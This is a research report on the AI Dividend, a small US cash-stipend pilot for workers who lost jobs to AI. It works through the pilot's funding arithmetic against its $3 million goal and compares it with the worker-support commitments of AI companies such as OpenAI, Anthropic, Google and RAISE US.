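# Funding the AI Dividend: from $300,000 toward a $3 million goal

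## What the AI Dividend is and who runs it

The AI Dividend is a small pilot programme in the United States that gives cash to people who have lost a job, pay or a job opening to artificial intelligence. It began paying in late March 2026. Each recipient gets about $1,000 a month for a limited time, along with training and mentoring, and the first group has between 25 and 50 people. Two nonprofit organisations, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, run the programme as a private charity without government backing. They started with about $300,000 and aimed to pay out $3 million during 2026, which they hoped to reach by pressing the large AI companies to contribute. Separate proposals to pay the whole public from AI wealth, through a tax or a publicly owned fund, also use the name.

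Technology companies had been cutting staff for some time when the AI Dividend started. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, put the layoffs at close to 400,000 tech workers since 2025, more than 150,000 of them in the first half of 2026, though how many of those jobs were lost because of AI is open to dispute. US workers who lose a job can usually claim unemployment insurance, a state-run program that replaces part of their wages, for no more than 26 weeks in most states. It does little for people still looking for work after a year, and nothing for graduates who never got a first job. Many of the pilot's first recipients were in one of these situations.

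Staff at the AI Commons Project decide who is eligible and admit people on a rolling basis, according to technology journalist Brian Merchant's report on the launch in his newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, as excerpted by a forum user, porcoesphino. Applicants start with an online survey on the project's website, according to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month to people*. Kaitlin Cort, the software engineer who founded What We Will, told Merchant that the programme focuses strongly on call centre workers, copywriters, journalists, creative workers and data annotators, who label material for training AI systems. The first intake still leaned towards software. Many were low-income tech workers, aspiring engineers who could not find work, or people laid off more than a year earlier. Cort teaches programming and had watched her own students fail to get hired,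 which partly explains the tilt. The organisers are also collecting data on how the money helps, Moneywise reports.

### The Fund for Guaranteed Income

The AI Commons Project is a subsidiary of an older charity, the Fund for Guaranteed Income, according to Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers*. This explains why some outlets name the fund as the organiser and others name the project. Guaranteed income is regular cash given to a chosen group, usually for a limited time, with no rules on how people spend it. The fund says on the donation site Propeller that it started in August 2020 to build the technical tools and political coalitions for such payments.

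Its first programme was the Compton Pledge, in Compton, a city just south of Los Angeles. The Jain Family Institute (2020), a partner in the scheme, announced that about 800 low-income residents would get regular cash for two years. Los Angeles Times' *The Compton Pledge* reported that recipients got between $300 and $600 a month. At those rates, paying 800 people for two years would cost about $5.8 million to $11.5 million. Los Angeles Sentinel's *Compton Pledge*, an early notice, put the number of people supported by the first $1 million at more than 1,770, including dependents. The fund's founder, Nika Soon-Shiong (2023), reported that it had paid out $6 million by March 2023.

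A second city programme followed in Long Beach, also in California. According to a report by the City of Long Beach, it began taking applications in December 2022 and paid $500 a month for a year to a first cohort of 250 very low-income households. Full payment to that cohort comes to $1.5 million.

The fund's total payout is less certain. AICV's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026), a local news brief from California's Coachella Valley, puts it at over $25 million before the AI Dividend began. The Compton programme, even at its upper estimate, and the first Long Beach cohort together account for only $13 million. The fund's 2023 tax filing, as summarised by Cause IQ, lists about $3.6 million in grants and contributions. At that rate, the fund would have needed about seven years to raise $25 million, and by March 2026 it had been running for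 five and a half. The $25 million may include public money that city governments paid out through the fund's systems but that never entered its accounts. Until the fund publishes a breakdown, the safer minimum is $7.5 million, made up of $6 million in Compton and $1.5 million in Long Beach.

Fifty monthly payments are a small task for an organisation that has paid 800 people at a time, even one that had three employees in 2023. Asking AI companies for money is newer to the fund. Its backers had mostly been foundations and charitable funds, and the largest grants in Cause IQ's listing are $2.4 million from Fidelity's charitable gift fund and $970,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Nick Salazar, chief operating officer in 2023, now speaks for the fund on the pilot as executive director. Soon-Shiong still held that post in 2024, according to InfluenceWatch's *Fund for Guaranteed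 Income*.

### What We Will

The other organiser, What We Will, is much younger. It describes itself as a worker centre, an organisation that gives practical help to workers, most of them without a union, and tries to organise them. It grew out of the Tech Workers Coalition, an all-volunteer network of tech employees and labour organisers, in response to the layoffs of 2025 and 2026. Its name comes from the slogan of the nineteenth-century campaign for the eight-hour day, which called for eight hours of work, eight of rest and eight "for what we will". In February 2026 it held a mass call with laid-off workers from Amazon and the *Washington Post*. The call, advertised in What We Will's *Join Our Mass Call* (2026), combined advice on severance with talk of campaigns for wider unemployment insurance and a four-day week.

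Before she worked in technology, Cort organised street vendors and domestic workers in New York and co-founded a centre for immigrant massage workers. As an engineer at a company called AidKit, she has built software for basic income pilots and government benefits. These details come from a January 2026 grant application that she and three others now on What We Will's team submitted under an earlier name, Union of the Future Unemployed. The application's first-year budget was $250,000, mostly for staff and software. The only cash for workers in the plan was a $10,000 mutual aid fund. The plan also listed "AI Transition Basic Income pilots" as an idea for one to four years ahead, to be set up with governments and with foundations interested in testing retraining. The AI Dividend was sending out money two months after the application, without government partners. Its partnership with an established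 payments charity presumably made the early start possible.

What We Will's motto for its support work is solidarity in place of charity, and its website criticises charities for a one-way flow of resources that relies on outside funders. A monthly stipend from donors comes very close to that description. The grant application suggests how Cort's group would reconcile the stipend with this view. It treats services as a first step. A worker comes for help in a crisis, stays for the community, learns some politics and ends up in a campaign for new laws. On that plan, the stipend is partly a way to build a constituency, and pressing AI companies to pay for it is itself a campaign. Salazar describes a narrower purpose, getting participants into another job before they "fall into permanent unemployment".

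The group's organising work includes a campaign with former Oracle staff. On 31 March 2026, days after the first stipends went out, Oracle laid off a large number of employees. Through Cort, laid-off workers in several countries formed a Slack channel that grew to hundreds of members, as Bansal reports, and drafted a joint appeal. The *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* asked for at least 16 weeks of severance plus two more for each year of service, six months of paid health cover, and a choice between six months of career services and $5,000 for retraining. It lists What We Will and the Tech Workers Coalition as coordinators. Oracle answered that it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those too, without result. Bansal puts the number of signatories at over 600, while the posted letter claims a little over 200 confirmed signers and 600 people in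 conversation, so either the list grew afterwards or the higher figure includes people who only joined the discussion.

Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program for AI job losses* (2026) reported in May that the AI Dividend was working with about 270 former Oracle employees. Fewer than 50 people were on the stipend, so most of the 270 must have been getting other kinds of help.

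### Guaranteed income, basic income and cash plus

Headlines have mostly called the AI Dividend a basic income. Universal basic income, or UBI, is regular cash paid to everyone, permanently and without conditions. Guaranteed income is more modest. The Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Guaranteed Income and Direct Cash Transfers* defines it as regular cash paid to members of a community, with no strings attached and no work requirement, meant to put a floor under their income. It adds that people sometimes call this "basic income" too, which causes much of the confusion between the terms. A third term, cash plus, covers cash combined with services such as training, mentoring or job referrals. For example, the center's *Guaranteed Income* describes a nonprofit in Malawi that gives caregivers $20 a month alongside intensive coaching.

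The AI Dividend is a cash plus programme for a chosen group. Salazar told Business Insider that UBI is "universal, unconditional, and it's supposed to be permanent", whereas his programme is targeted, conditional and time-limited. When the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and advocates, reposted the opening of Merchant's article, it added a notice at the top saying that the article's use of "basic income" does not meet its definition. BIEN reserves the term for regular cash that goes to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. The AI Dividend is not universal because it picks 50 people from a survey.

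Cash pilots are common in the United States. Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* counts more than 250 of them across forty states and the District of Columbia. The group, which campaigns for cash policies, now argues for tying payments to life transitions, saying the public already accepts that people deserve support at those times. The AI Dividend applies similar reasoning to one kind of transition, and AICV's brief calls it the first US cash programme aimed explicitly at workers displaced by AI.

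On the terms themselves, the two fullest accounts differ. Merchant wrote at the launch and Business Insider two months later.

| | Merchant, March 2026, as quoted by BIEN and porcoesphino | Business Insider, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | up to $1,000 |
| Duration | a year, running into 2027 | six to twelve months |
| Recipients | 25 to 50 | nearly 50 |
| Conditions | "no-strings" | only for AI-displaced workers |
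| The $3 million | a plan that relies on AI companies contributing | a sum the programme "will distribute" |

Some of these differences are only in wording. Salazar seems to call the programme conditional because a person must have lost work to AI to get in, while Merchant's "no-strings" most naturally means that recipients can then spend the money as they like. Training was already part of the plan in March, when Salazar told Merchant, in a remark that Moneywise quotes, that the pilot "combines cash with reskilling". But up to $1,000 for as little as six months is less than $1,000 for a year, so either the organisers reduced the offer as the group filled up or the first reports rounded it up. Business Insider does not report whether someone who skips the training, or finds a job in the fourth month, keeps the stipend. If the stipend depended on attendance, it would be closer to a training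 grant than to guaranteed income. In both March and May, the organisers had announced only $300,000, and the $3 million was still a target.

Cort thinks training has to go beyond video courses and give participants a mentor and a project with real users that they can put on a résumé. Some participants may be advised to leave technology for healthcare or a skilled trade. Salazar adds that retraining is very hard for people without resources, and that some participants are facing homelessness.

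Dean Grey is the only recipient Business Insider profiles at any length. He drove trucks before moving into technology, went through several coding bootcamps and got a short-term contract. When it ended, he sent out hundreds of applications without getting a job. He describes trouble getting hired rather than losing a job to AI, and it is hard to establish in any single case whether AI is the cause. He called the monthly cheques "amazing", but had as much to say about the rest of the programme. He said the curriculum was still developing, but he immediately noticed the company of other people and having structure in his days again. His project is a chatbot to answer newly unemployed people's questions about health cover, unemployment benefits and where to meet people who might help them find work.

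## What $300,000 and $3 million pay for

A stipend like Grey's, at $1,000 a month, costs $12,000 for a full year. The $300,000 the organisers had at the launch pays for 25 people for twelve months, or 50 people for six, with nothing left for staff, mentors or training. Supporting 50 people for a full year would cost $600,000.

These sums may explain why the reported length of the stipend fell from a year in March to between six and twelve months in May, when Business Insider counted nearly 50 participants. The organisers may have filled the places first and then shortened some awards to fit the budget, perhaps hoping to extend them later with money from companies.

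Paying 50 people the full stipend costs $50,000 a month. If all of them had started in late March, the August payment would have used up the $300,000. Because staff admitted people on a rolling basis, some awards must have ended after August, though probably not long after. Someone who joined in late May for six months would have received their last payment in October. The organisers would have needed another $200,000 to keep 50 people on the full stipend from March to December.

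### Staff, mentors and training

All of this assumes that every dollar reaches a recipient. The accounts of the Fund for Guaranteed Income, the AI Commons Project's parent charity, give some idea of what it costs to run cash programmes. GuideStar's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, a copy of the fund's 2023 tax filing, lists $3.7 million in grants out of $5.0 million spent. For 2024, Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, shows $3.4 million in cash to individuals out of $4.9 million spent. For each dollar it handed out, the fund spent another 35 cents in 2023 and 42 cents in 2024. In 2022, when it paid out much less, the figure was 49 cents.

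If the pilot had to cover costs at those rates from its first $300,000, it could pay only 16 to 18 people for a year. The rates are a rough guide at best. About a quarter of the fund's 2024 overhead was depreciation, an accounting charge for assets it already had, and an existing payments system can add 50 people at little extra cost. Mentoring, however, would raise the pilot's costs because it takes staff time for every participant. In its grant application before the launch, What We Will put its own first-year budget at $250,000, almost as much as the seed money. The organisers have probably reserved the $300,000 for stipends and are paying their staff from other sources, because stipends for the cohorts they announced would use all of it.

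### Paying out $3 million in 2026

The organisers' goal was to distribute $3 million within the calendar year. A person who joined in late March could receive only ten payments by the end of December, so fifty such people would get $500,000, a sixth of the goal. To reach $3 million, the programme would have needed 300 people on the stipend from the first month. Those 300 would still have been due two payments each in early 2027, which would have added $600,000 and brought the total commitment to $3.6 million.

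The programme started with at most 50 people. If the first 50 stayed on the stipend until December, the remaining $2.5 million would have to go to newcomers. Newcomers who joined later would receive fewer payments, so each month without new money raised the number of people the programme would have to add.

| New stipends start in | Payments left in 2026 | Extra people needed | Cost in 2027 of completing their year |
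|---|---|---|---|
| June | 7 | 357 | $1.8 million |
| August | 5 | 500 | $3.5 million |
| October | 3 | 833 | $7.5 million |
| December | 1 | 2,500 | $27.5 million |

If a company had given the money in October, the programme would have had to find, check and enrol about 830 people at once and pay them for three months. It would then have had to stop after a quarter of the promised year or raise another $7.5 million for 2027. Six-month awards would have reduced the 2027 cost to $2.5 million.

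The fund could have handled the payments. It sent out more than $3 million in 2023, with three employees, and again in 2024, with six. Its grants for 2022 to 2024 total about $9.0 million, more than the $7.5 million that its Compton and Long Beach figures support but far less than the $25 million that AICV reported. But those programmes mostly sent cash to low-income residents. Running the AI Dividend also means judging whether each applicant lost work to AI, then finding that person a mentor and a project, and there is no evidence in the fund's accounts that it could do this for 800 people in a few weeks.

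Even in December, the organisers could still have met the goal by paying each person a whole year's stipend at once. At $12,000 each, the $2.5 million would have covered about 208 people. But a lump sum is a different kind of help from a monthly income, and the organisers have not proposed one.

### Raising $3 million

Raising $3 million is a separate aim and an easier one to plan around. The money would fund 250 full-year awards, whenever it came in, if someone else paid for the staff. If the programme had to cover overheads at the fund's past rates, the same sum would support about 168 to 185 people. To give recipients the full $3 million at those rates, the organisers would have to raise between $4.0 million and $4.5 million.

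The programme could have raised $3 million without paying out $3 million by the end of the year. If the full amount had arrived on 1 October and 250 people had started year-long stipends that month, they would have received $750,000 by the end of December. Even if the first 50 recipients had received the most they could, the year's payout would have been $1.25 million, less than half the goal. This would still have been better for displaced workers than rushing to spend the money by the end of December, since each of them would have had a whole year to look for work or retrain.

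The fund has raised sums of this size before. Contributions and grants came to $9.7 million in 2022, $3.6 million in 2023 and $4.8 million in 2024. But much of the recent money was public. Government grants supplied $3.4 million of the 2024 total, according to Siviq, almost exactly what the fund paid out to individuals that year. Other donors gave about $1.4 million. The AI Dividend has no government backing, so raising $3 million for this one programme would take more than twice what private donors gave the whole fund in 2024.

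### The goal beside the number of displaced workers

Even the full $3 million would not cover a year's stipend for everyone already in touch with the organisers. A year of stipends for the roughly 270 former Oracle employees whom the programme was helping in May would cost $3.24 million, and that excludes recipients who never worked at Oracle.

National figures are much larger. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported this December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 87,000 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first five months of 2026. AICV cited a forecast, based on a survey of chief financial officers, that AI-related job losses would reach 502,000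 in 2026, nine times the 2025 level.

| Group | People | One year of stipends | Share that $3 million covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Oracle employees in touch with the programme | about 270 | $3.24 million | 93% |
| Job cuts put down to AI, January to May 2026 (Challenger) | 87,000 | $1.04 billion | 0.3% |
| Layoffs companies attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | 208,000 | $2.5 billion | 0.1% |
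| AI-related job losses forecast for 2026 (finance chiefs) | 502,000 | $6.0 billion | 0.05% |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together, and companies have their own reasons for blaming or not blaming AI. Not everyone in these counts would need a stipend, since many people who lost a job in 2023 have found another. But layoff counts leave out graduates who never got a first job and freelance copywriters whose clients stopped hiring them, and the AI Dividend is meant for both groups.

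Even if only one in ten of the people in Goldman's figure needed help for a year, the stipends would cost about $250 million, more than eighty times the organisers' goal. RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, is a much larger private effort, at $500 million according to Fortune (2026). Spending that entire sum on stipends at the AI Dividend's rate would support about 42,000 people for a year, only a fifth of Goldman's count.

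With either $300,000 or $3 million, the AI Dividend can help some people and test a way of helping them, but it cannot serve as a safety net for displaced workers in general. Its organisers, Cort and Salazar, told Business Insider that they wanted to test what such a safety net could look like.

### Where the funding stood in December 2026

The donor of the first $300,000 is not publicly known. The launch reports call the money initial or seed funding and name no donor. A large AI company is an unlikely source, since AICV noted on 25 March that the organisers were soliciting these companies, including Anthropic, and that none had publicly committed money. What We Will is also unlikely, because two months earlier it was applying for a grant to cover its own first year.

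The Fund for Guaranteed Income could plausibly have paid the $300,000 from its own reserves, although no document confirms this. It held $8.0 million in cash at the end of 2024. About $3.6 million of this corresponded to money it was passing on for others or had received in advance from governments. The $300,000 would have been a small part of the remaining $4.4 million or so, though some of that may have been committed to other programmes. Cause IQ lists several earlier grants to the fund, including $1.2 million from Rising Communities for general support, but its records stop at 2023, long before the pilot.

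Tax filings will not settle the matter soon. Salazar signed the fund's 2023 return in November 2024, and at that pace the 2026 return will appear in late 2027. It will combine all the fund's programmes, and US charities can withhold donors' names from the public version. If a foundation gave the seed money, the grant should eventually appear in the foundation's own return. A gift directly from a company might never become public unless the company or the organisers announced it.

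The latest known totals, from May 2026, are $300,000 raised and nearly 50 people on the stipend. Web and news searches in early December 2026 for the programme, its two organisers and the fund found no later figures for money raised, money paid out or people enrolled, and the available tax data end with 2024. The organisers had set out to publicly press some of the world's best-known companies for money, so they would probably have announced a large gift from one of them. The lack of such news is fairly good evidence that no large gift had come, but weaker evidence about small ones. The organisers may also have published a total that no news outlet picked up.

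Business Insider reported in May that the programme "will distribute" $3 million within a year, which could be read as news of such a gift. The article left out the condition, found in launch reports such as Gizmodo's, that the big AI companies help to pay. It named no new donor, and its other figures do not fit a funded plan. Distributing $3 million in twelve months would take $250,000 a month, but nearly 50 people at up to $1,000 each account for no more than $50,000 of that.

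If the organisers raised nothing after May, they can have paid out at most the $300,000 they had announced, a tenth of the goal, and most of the first group's stipends will have ended by the autumn. If they raised enough to keep paying all 50 people the full amount through December, the total would be about $500,000. With one monthly payment left in the year, they can't reach $3 million in 2026 in either case.

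## How AI companies responded

There is no public record of a gift from any major AI company to the AI Dividend. AICV reported none at the launch in March 2026, and news searches up to early December found none since from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or Anthropic.

There is no public record of a refusal. Apart from Anthropic, the companies the organisers approached are not publicly known, nor are the sums they asked for or the answers they got. A company could have refused privately, not replied, or given without announcing it.

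A quiet grant could most easily have come from the People-First AI Fund, which OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, set up in 2025 to support American charities. Its first round gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, about $195,000 each. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists six recipients of a further $9.5 million, five in health and one in journalism. A second round, announced in October 2026, gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, about $307,000 each. These announcements describe only a few of the more than 370 awards, and neither of the pilot's organisers is among the grantees described.

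OpenAI's rules make a grant possible but not especially likely. *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) limited the first round to charities with budgets under $10 million and gave preference to those above $500,000. The Fund for Guaranteed Income fits that range, spending about $5 million a year, but What We Will's planned first-year budget of $250,000 is below the preferred minimum. The AI Commons Project probably could not have applied in its own name, since OpenAI ruled out programmes housed within larger institutions. OpenAI also excluded groups that would use the money for regranting, which may or may not have covered stipends. The grants were unrestricted, so if the Fund for Guaranteed Income received one, it could have spent the money on the pilot without any announcement mentioning the AI Dividend.

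### OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation

The foundation's main commitment on jobs and incomes is an initial $250 million, announced in May 2026. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, divides the work into three areas: measuring how AI changes the economy, supporting workers and communities through near-term disruption, and developing new ways to share the gains. The foundation has not said how it will split the money among them.

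The plans for near-term support come close to what the AI Dividend does. Siddarth and Zaremba write that people may need support while they look for work, easier access to unemployment insurance, and help translating their experience into new roles. They also want to expand wage insurance, which covers part of the lost income when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. A stipend for job seekers would fit the first need. The foundation said it would make grants to outside organisations, hold open calls and announce its first initiatives later in 2026. No grants from the $250 million were publicly known by early December.

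In October the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership to improve city services with AI. The Rockefeller Foundation lists economic mobility among the services that cities can propose to improve. Any benefit to a displaced worker would come through a city office. It is unclear whether the OpenAI Foundation counts its share of the partnership towards the $250 million.

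The People-First AI Fund also funds services. Economic opportunity was one of its three themes in 2025, and OpenAI invited applications from groups that prepare people for new jobs or help workers build economic security. The 2026 themes were community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes grantees such as JustFix, which helps New York renters deal with eviction, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which plans to make its concert archive searchable. A laid-off copywriter who is behind on the rent might well use JustFix, but its services are not limited to people who have lost work.

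OpenAI itself has given much less than the foundation. In August 2026 it chose 14 policy projects from more than 400 applicants and gave them $1 million in total, or about $71,000 each on average, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes each project, and about half concern work, incomes or tax. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link early signs of job disruption to policies that governments could adopt in response. The Centre for European Policy Studies will study how productivity gains spread across European workers and firms. Its project is titled *Sharing the AI Dividend* but is unrelated to the American pilot. Other grants went to subjects such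 as biosecurity and hospital records. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027.

In November OpenAI gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to teach AI skills to up to 25,000 young people, with priority for those out of work and education. At full enrolment that is £40 per person, which can pay for a short course but not for living costs.

### Anthropic

Anthropic announced two commitments totalling $350 million on 10 June 2026. The larger is $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay outside researchers to run trials and evaluate public policies. The fund grew out of a programme Anthropic had started a year earlier, which offered research awards of $10,000 to $50,000. Those awards could fund data analysis but could hardly cover a year of payments to a group of participants. The new fund has enough money for large trials.

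Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, published on 22 July 2026, lists five priorities, including how employers use AI, how people can get through a change of work, and how to modernise income support. A trial of income support has to pay its participants, so some of the $200 million could end up as cash for displaced workers. The AI Dividend could in principle apply, as its organisers already collect data on how the stipend helps. But it would be a weak candidate for a fund meant to support major trials, because it has a rolling intake of at most 50 people and no announced comparison group. No awards from the fund were on record by early December.

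The other $150 million is for a national fellowship. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI*, reported that the fellowship would help early-career professionals bring the benefits of AI to communities across the United States. An Associated Press headline from the same week described Anthropic hiring 1,000 coaches for nonprofits, probably under this program. If so, the budget is $150,000 per fellow. It might give a good job to a graduate who could not find a first one, but the fellowship is not specifically for people displaced by AI.

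### RAISE US

RAISE US brings together more of the large AI companies than any other effort to help workers. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched it on 25 June 2026 with more than $500 million secured and a goal of $1 billion. *RAISE US* (Constantin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as the anchor backers, alongside companies from other industries such as Bank of America, Mastercard and the drugmaker Eli Lilly. *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI is taking part through its foundation.

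On 29 October Apple, AT&T, Google, Walmart and the family of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos joined RAISE US, which took total commitments past $735 million. Allen (2026), in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*, notes that the group does not disclose individual donations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the total came from AI companies, or whether the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic count their gifts separately from the programmes they announced in May and June.

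The work begins in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Axios reports that the plans include wage insurance, incentives for companies to retrain workers instead of laying them off, career coaching that uses AI, and short courses that lead to a credential. The plans also include help for displaced workers who want to start a business, and paid service years that lead high school graduates towards AI-related careers. According to PYMNTS, most of the budget will go to pilot programmes, which a staff of about 15 will oversee. RAISE US had not published a spending total by early December.

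Some of this would give people cash, but wage insurance pays only after a person finds a new job, and a service year pays only people who take a placement. The retraining incentives go to employers. Under the plans announced so far, someone like Dean Grey, who sent hundreds of applications without getting a job, could get coaching or a course but would have no income while taking it. That could change, as Raimondo told Allen in October that the new money would also help strengthen the safety net for people whose jobs AI affects, though she did not say how.

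### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has come closest to funding something like the AI Dividend. It helped pay for pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that gave participants roughly $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). Each person received about $15,600, 30% more than the AI Dividend's full award. The pilots were not meant for people who had lost work to AI. Eli Tan, a *New York Times* reporter who followed recipients for a year, described a mother in Santa Cruz who was attending community college while supporting a toddler. Within three months she was also helping her mother and sister, who had moved in after a death in the family. Marketplace does not give Google's share of the cost, but the pilots show that at least one large AI company will help fund regular payments without waiting for the government to take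 the lead.

Google's larger commitments are for education and training. In the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (September 2025), the company described a $1 billion commitment to American education and job training. Most of what it specified was for schools and colleges, including free access to its Gemini model for every high school and $150 million in grants over three years. In June 2026, Axios reported a further $50 million from Google for training in skilled trades. The company's gift to RAISE US in October, of an undisclosed amount, was in addition to these commitments.

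Meta is putting $115 million into a training programme that ends with a guaranteed job at a data centre. The programme may be worth more than a year of stipends to someone who can do that work and live near a site, because it leads to a wage. It is less useful to a laid-off journalist with children in school in another state.

xAI has no comparable commitment on record. Musk has said that some form of "universal high income" may become necessary, as AICV noted when the pilot launched, but he was talking about a future economy and did not offer to fund such an income. Microsoft's main contribution on record is its undisclosed share of RAISE US. Amazon also gave to RAISE US, and Axios counts it among companies that have spent more than $1 billion on retraining while speeding up warehouse automation.

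### What reaches a displaced worker

The table sorts these commitments by the help they could offer someone who has lost work to AI. The last column shows what the funders are known to have awarded or spent by early December 2026.

| Commitment | Announced | Sum | What could reach a displaced worker | Awarded or spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, US education and job training | by September 2025 | $1 billion | training, mostly for students | no total known |
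| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund, first round | September 2025 | $50 million | services from local charities | all awarded |
| OpenAI Foundation, economic futures | May 2026 | $250 million | not yet settled, could include support for job seekers | none known |
| Anthropic, research fund | June 2026 | $200 million | research, with cash possible inside a trial | none known |
| Anthropic, fellowship | June 2026 | $150 million | nothing direct, except for those who become fellows | no total known |
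| Google, skilled trades | June 2026 | $50 million | training | no total known |
| Meta, data centre training | June 2026 | $115 million | training and a job | no total known |
| RAISE US, many donors | June and October 2026 | over $735 million | training, coaching, wage insurance | no total known |
| OpenAI, policy grants | August 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | research | all awarded |
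| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund, second round | October 2026 | $50 million | services from local charities | all awarded |
| OpenAI and Rockefeller foundations, city services | October 2026 | $50 million | services from city governments | none known |
| Google, Bay Area cash pilots | before October 2026 | not known | cash, but not aimed at people displaced by AI | a year of payments |

The AI Dividend gives displaced workers a regular income while they look for work, and no company on this list does the same. Anthropic's research fund and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million could pay for such an income, but neither funder has said it will.

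Lack of money does not explain the gap. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million and Anthropic's two commitments total $600 million. The pilot's $3 million goal is 0.5% of that sum and 0.4% of what RAISE US has secured. RAISE US's commitments grew by more than $200 million between June and October, enough to cover the goal more than sixty times. Even the fourteen policy grants, small by the companies' standards, cost more than three times the pilot's seed money.

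These comparisons are based on promised money, however, while the pilot has already paid people. Apart from the grants to local charities, funders will pay out most of the company money over several years, and donors to RAISE US made multiyear commitments. For much of 2026, a displaced worker could get more immediate help from a programme with $300,000 than from funds hundreds of times its size.

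### The case for research, training and state partnerships

The funders' best reason for not simply handing out money is the number of people who may need it. The money RAISE US has secured would cover about three years of stipends for a tenth of the people in Goldman Sachs's count of AI layoffs. Governments already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on higher education, training and unemployment insurance. According to the launch release, which the Rockefeller Foundation posted as *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), too little of that spending depends on results. If pilots in four states showed how to spend even 1% of it better, the gain would exceed what private stipends could offer. The group wants to give other states and employers a model to copy.

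That explains the choice of research and pilots. The choice of states reflects Raimondo's view, which she shared with Allen, that federal action was not "remotely keeping pace" with people's worries about AI. Governors and employers can start sooner. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that her backers still expected to need federal action eventually, to spread successful policies to states and employers that are slow to adopt them, and that Raimondo had been in touch with the acting labor secretary. Much of the value of RAISE US therefore depends on governments using what it learns.

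A second argument is that work gives people more than wages. The backers of RAISE US emphasise this, the Inquirer reports, and so they concentrate on helping people move into new jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly called basic income "better than nothing" but would prefer a society in which everyone can contribute, according to Gizmodo. Grey's experience gives this view some support, since he valued the company and structure he found in the AI Dividend as well as the money. But the programme that provided them also paid him, and, as Salazar points out, it is hard to retrain without resources.

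The funders also stress how little anyone knows about what is coming. Siddarth and Zaremba want better data on where the gains from AI go, because income statistics may miss much of the change. They also want to test policies before the need is urgent and build up the public offices that would run them, since a well-designed programme fails if nobody can deliver it. They describe the evidence on traditional retraining as mixed and expect workers to need broader support.

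Anthropic has gone further and tied its proposals to the level of unemployment. Its policy framework sets out government responses to a national rate of 5%, 10%, and an unprecedented level that it does not specify. Huamani reports that basic income appears only in the last case, alongside ways to fund it. The US rate was 4.3% when the framework came out, so by this reasoning permanent cash for everyone was premature in 2026. That does not count against a temporary stipend for a chosen group, since a low national rate does little for someone like a call centre worker who has been out of work for more than a year.

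These are good reasons not to use private donations as a national safety net, but the AI Dividend is only a test of such a safety net. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic also say they want to test ideas. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, including kinds that private firms do not usually finance. A $3 million test of cash with mentoring would fit that offer.

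Timing is probably part of the explanation. In March, when the organisers began asking, the OpenAI Foundation had not announced its $250 million, Anthropic had not announced its research fund and RAISE US did not exist, so there was no obvious office to handle an unsolicited request for stipends. Later in the year there were funds to apply to, but each had its own themes and procedures. The companies may also have been wary because the organisers meant to press them in public, and because paying a stipend to people "displaced by AI" would come close to accepting responsibility for their job losses. None of the companies has given this as a reason, so it remains a guess.

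### Who chooses the remedy

Critics object that the companies whose products may put people out of work are choosing how society helps those people. When RAISE US launched, the technology news site The Decoder wrote that Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI stand to gain the most if businesses adopt AI widely, and that this raises questions about the group's independence.

Some of the commitments support this worry. Meta needs to build data centres and trains people for jobs in them, and Google's funding for skilled trades helps with a similar shortage of workers. Google counts free access to Gemini towards its education pledge, and OpenAI paid up to half the value of its policy grants in credits for its own models. This help can still be useful to recipients. But a sponsor that prefers remedies that also bring it electricians or future customers will tend not to fund a plain monthly payment,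 because it provides neither.

Training also treats unemployment as a shortage of skills, which a course can fix if there are jobs at the end of it. The Inquirer pointed out that AI may not create jobs as fast as it destroys them. Jack Malde, who studied workforce policy at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told the paper that long-term income support might be necessary even with better ways to move people into new work. He said strong safety-net programmes would also be needed because jobs that look resilient now might not stay that way.

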